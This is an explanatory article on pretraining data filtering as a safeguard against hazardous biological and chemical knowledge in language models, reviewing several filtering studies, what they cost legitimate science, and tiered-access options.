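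Whether a model can infer a fact missing from its training data depends on the kind of fact. A model can conclude from general knowledge that boiling water harms yeast, but not that one village lets its dough rest for 19 hours instead of 16. Filtering should therefore work best on arbitrary details and experimental results, and less well on anything that follows from general principles. Leading models can now prove new mathematical theorems, so they can probably work out more from general principles than GPT-4 could, but they still can't deduce the result of an experiment that could have gone either way.

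*The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, by Wei, Siegel and Henderson, describes a study in which Scale AI, Princeton and others found that filtered knowledge may persist in models trained on DNA and protein sequences.

### Results from developers

Anthropic published a filtering experiment of its own in August 2025. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, tried to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Filtering lowered a medium-sized model's score on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. They describe this as a 33% reduction, because they count only the part of the score above guessing:

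1 − (30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 0.33

Both descriptions are correct, but the drop is less than three percentage points, and even the unfiltered model scored only a little above chance. The filter caused no significant loss on ordinary tests.

The experiment also showed that choosing a filter is hard. Chen and colleagues compared six methods on artificial test documents, and a prompted version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best. It was too expensive to run on all the training data, so they used it to recheck documents that a smaller classifier had flagged. This filtering was meant to lower the model's score on the hazardous questions, but the resulting model scored slightly higher than the unfiltered one. Filtering with the small classifier alone did lower the score. Real web pages probably differ from the artificial documents in ways that the first comparison didn't measure.

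Rathi and Radford tested a more precise approach on a harmless substitute, medicine. A document filter must keep or discard a whole article about a baking festival if one paragraph contains the unwanted recipe. Their method removes only the tokens in that paragraph and keeps the rest. They measured its effect as

slowdown = computation used to train the filtered model / computation an unfiltered model needs to do equally well

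After token filtering, the largest model tested, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than one seven-thousandth of the computation. With document filtering, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. The token-filtered model scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. When asked about health, models trained with token filtering often wrote nonsense, and one described bone cysts as a type of bacteria.

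The slowdown grew with model size, which is encouraging, but leading models are far larger than any in the experiment. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse if very capable models can learn a subject from the few examples that a filter misses or a search tool supplies.

Published accounts of filtering in released models contain much less detail. OpenAI's *gpt oss*, on two downloadable models from 2025, mentions removing hazardous biosecurity knowledge with filters first built for GPT-4o, but does not isolate their effect. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes removing duplicates, personal data and sexually explicit content, and leaves filters for specific harms to future work. Removing duplicates should reduce verbatim recall on every subject, but it does not remove any subject entirely from the training data.

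### The cost to science

A filter can discard a lot of useful text. On a test set with many biology papers, the word list in *Deep Ignorance* caught 98% of the target documents, but 56% of the documents it flagged were harmless. The list included terms for common laboratory techniques and parts of the immune system, which also appear in papers on vaccines and cancer.

The classifier also made mistakes, partly because O'Brien and colleagues preferred removing too much to removing too little. They removed a document if the classifier gave any part of it more than about a 1% chance of being on the target subject. The removed documents included an article on a cancelled basketball tournament, a question about protecting computer code, and a report on research that might help lung-transplant patients. Raising the threshold to 50% and using the classifier throughout would have removed less than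 1% of the web documents instead of 8.4%.

O'Brien and colleagues kept the loss of general ability small, partly by replacing documents removed from the final stage of training with related ones that the classifier had approved. But their models scored only 45% on MMLU and would have been little use to a virologist even without filtering, so the experiments could not reveal much damage to advanced research skills.

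Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, tested two filters on a small model trained on Wikipedia. One removed only articles about biology, while the other also removed those about medicine, chemistry and the environment. They compared both with a method that confines biology to a separate set of weights and deletes those weights after training. For the same loss of other knowledge, this method removed more biology than either filter, but it needed about 6% more computation to reach the same general ability.

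In an experiment with children's stories in English and Spanish, Shilov and colleagues found that a filter for Spanish stories quickly became less effective when it missed a few. Their own method was less affected by such mistakes, but it left the model somewhat worse at English than filtering did.

The more serious cost comes from trying to remove comprehension as well as recall. The bread example shows why:

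| What the developer removes | What the model can do with a pasted recipe | Who else loses |
|---|---|---|
| One regional recipe | Explain it and suggest repairs | Almost nobody |
| All bread recipes | Explain much of it from general knowledge of yeast and flour | People who bake |
| Everything about yeast and fermentation | Read it out, but rarely explain a failure | Bakers, brewers and biologists |

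A developer could remove papers on hazardous procedures from the training data with little effect on most users, but the model would still understand cells, infection and laboratory methods, so it could still help an attacker troubleshoot. Only removing those subjects too would do much to prevent this, and it would also make the model less helpful to people developing vaccines, diagnosing diseases or teaching biology.

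Better classifiers can reduce accidental losses such as the basketball article, but they can't remove this conflict, because the same general knowledge serves both purposes. Rathi and Radford also acknowledge that their classifier identifies text about a subject, while some of the text that makes a model capable in that subject may be about something else. The arithmetic experiments described earlier suggest the same, since models' reasoning drew on methods that appeared in many documents.

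The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that filtering seems to work better on broad areas of knowledge than on narrow behaviours. However, broad filters also remove the most knowledge that researchers could use.

Developers could avoid some of the drawbacks of filtering by offering two models, a filtered one for the public and a full one for approved scientists. Rathi and Radford think the developer would not have to train the second model from scratch, because teaching the removed material to a filtered model should be reasonably efficient for a developer, though still expensive for an attacker. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a simpler arrangement, in which everyone uses the filtered model but only trusted users can connect it to a database of sensitive papers. This relies on the model's ability to work from supplied text, which also limits filtering as a safeguard. Under either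 arrangement, someone would have to decide who qualifies, and a student or a scientist at a small, little-known laboratory might find it harder to get approval than an employee of a large company.
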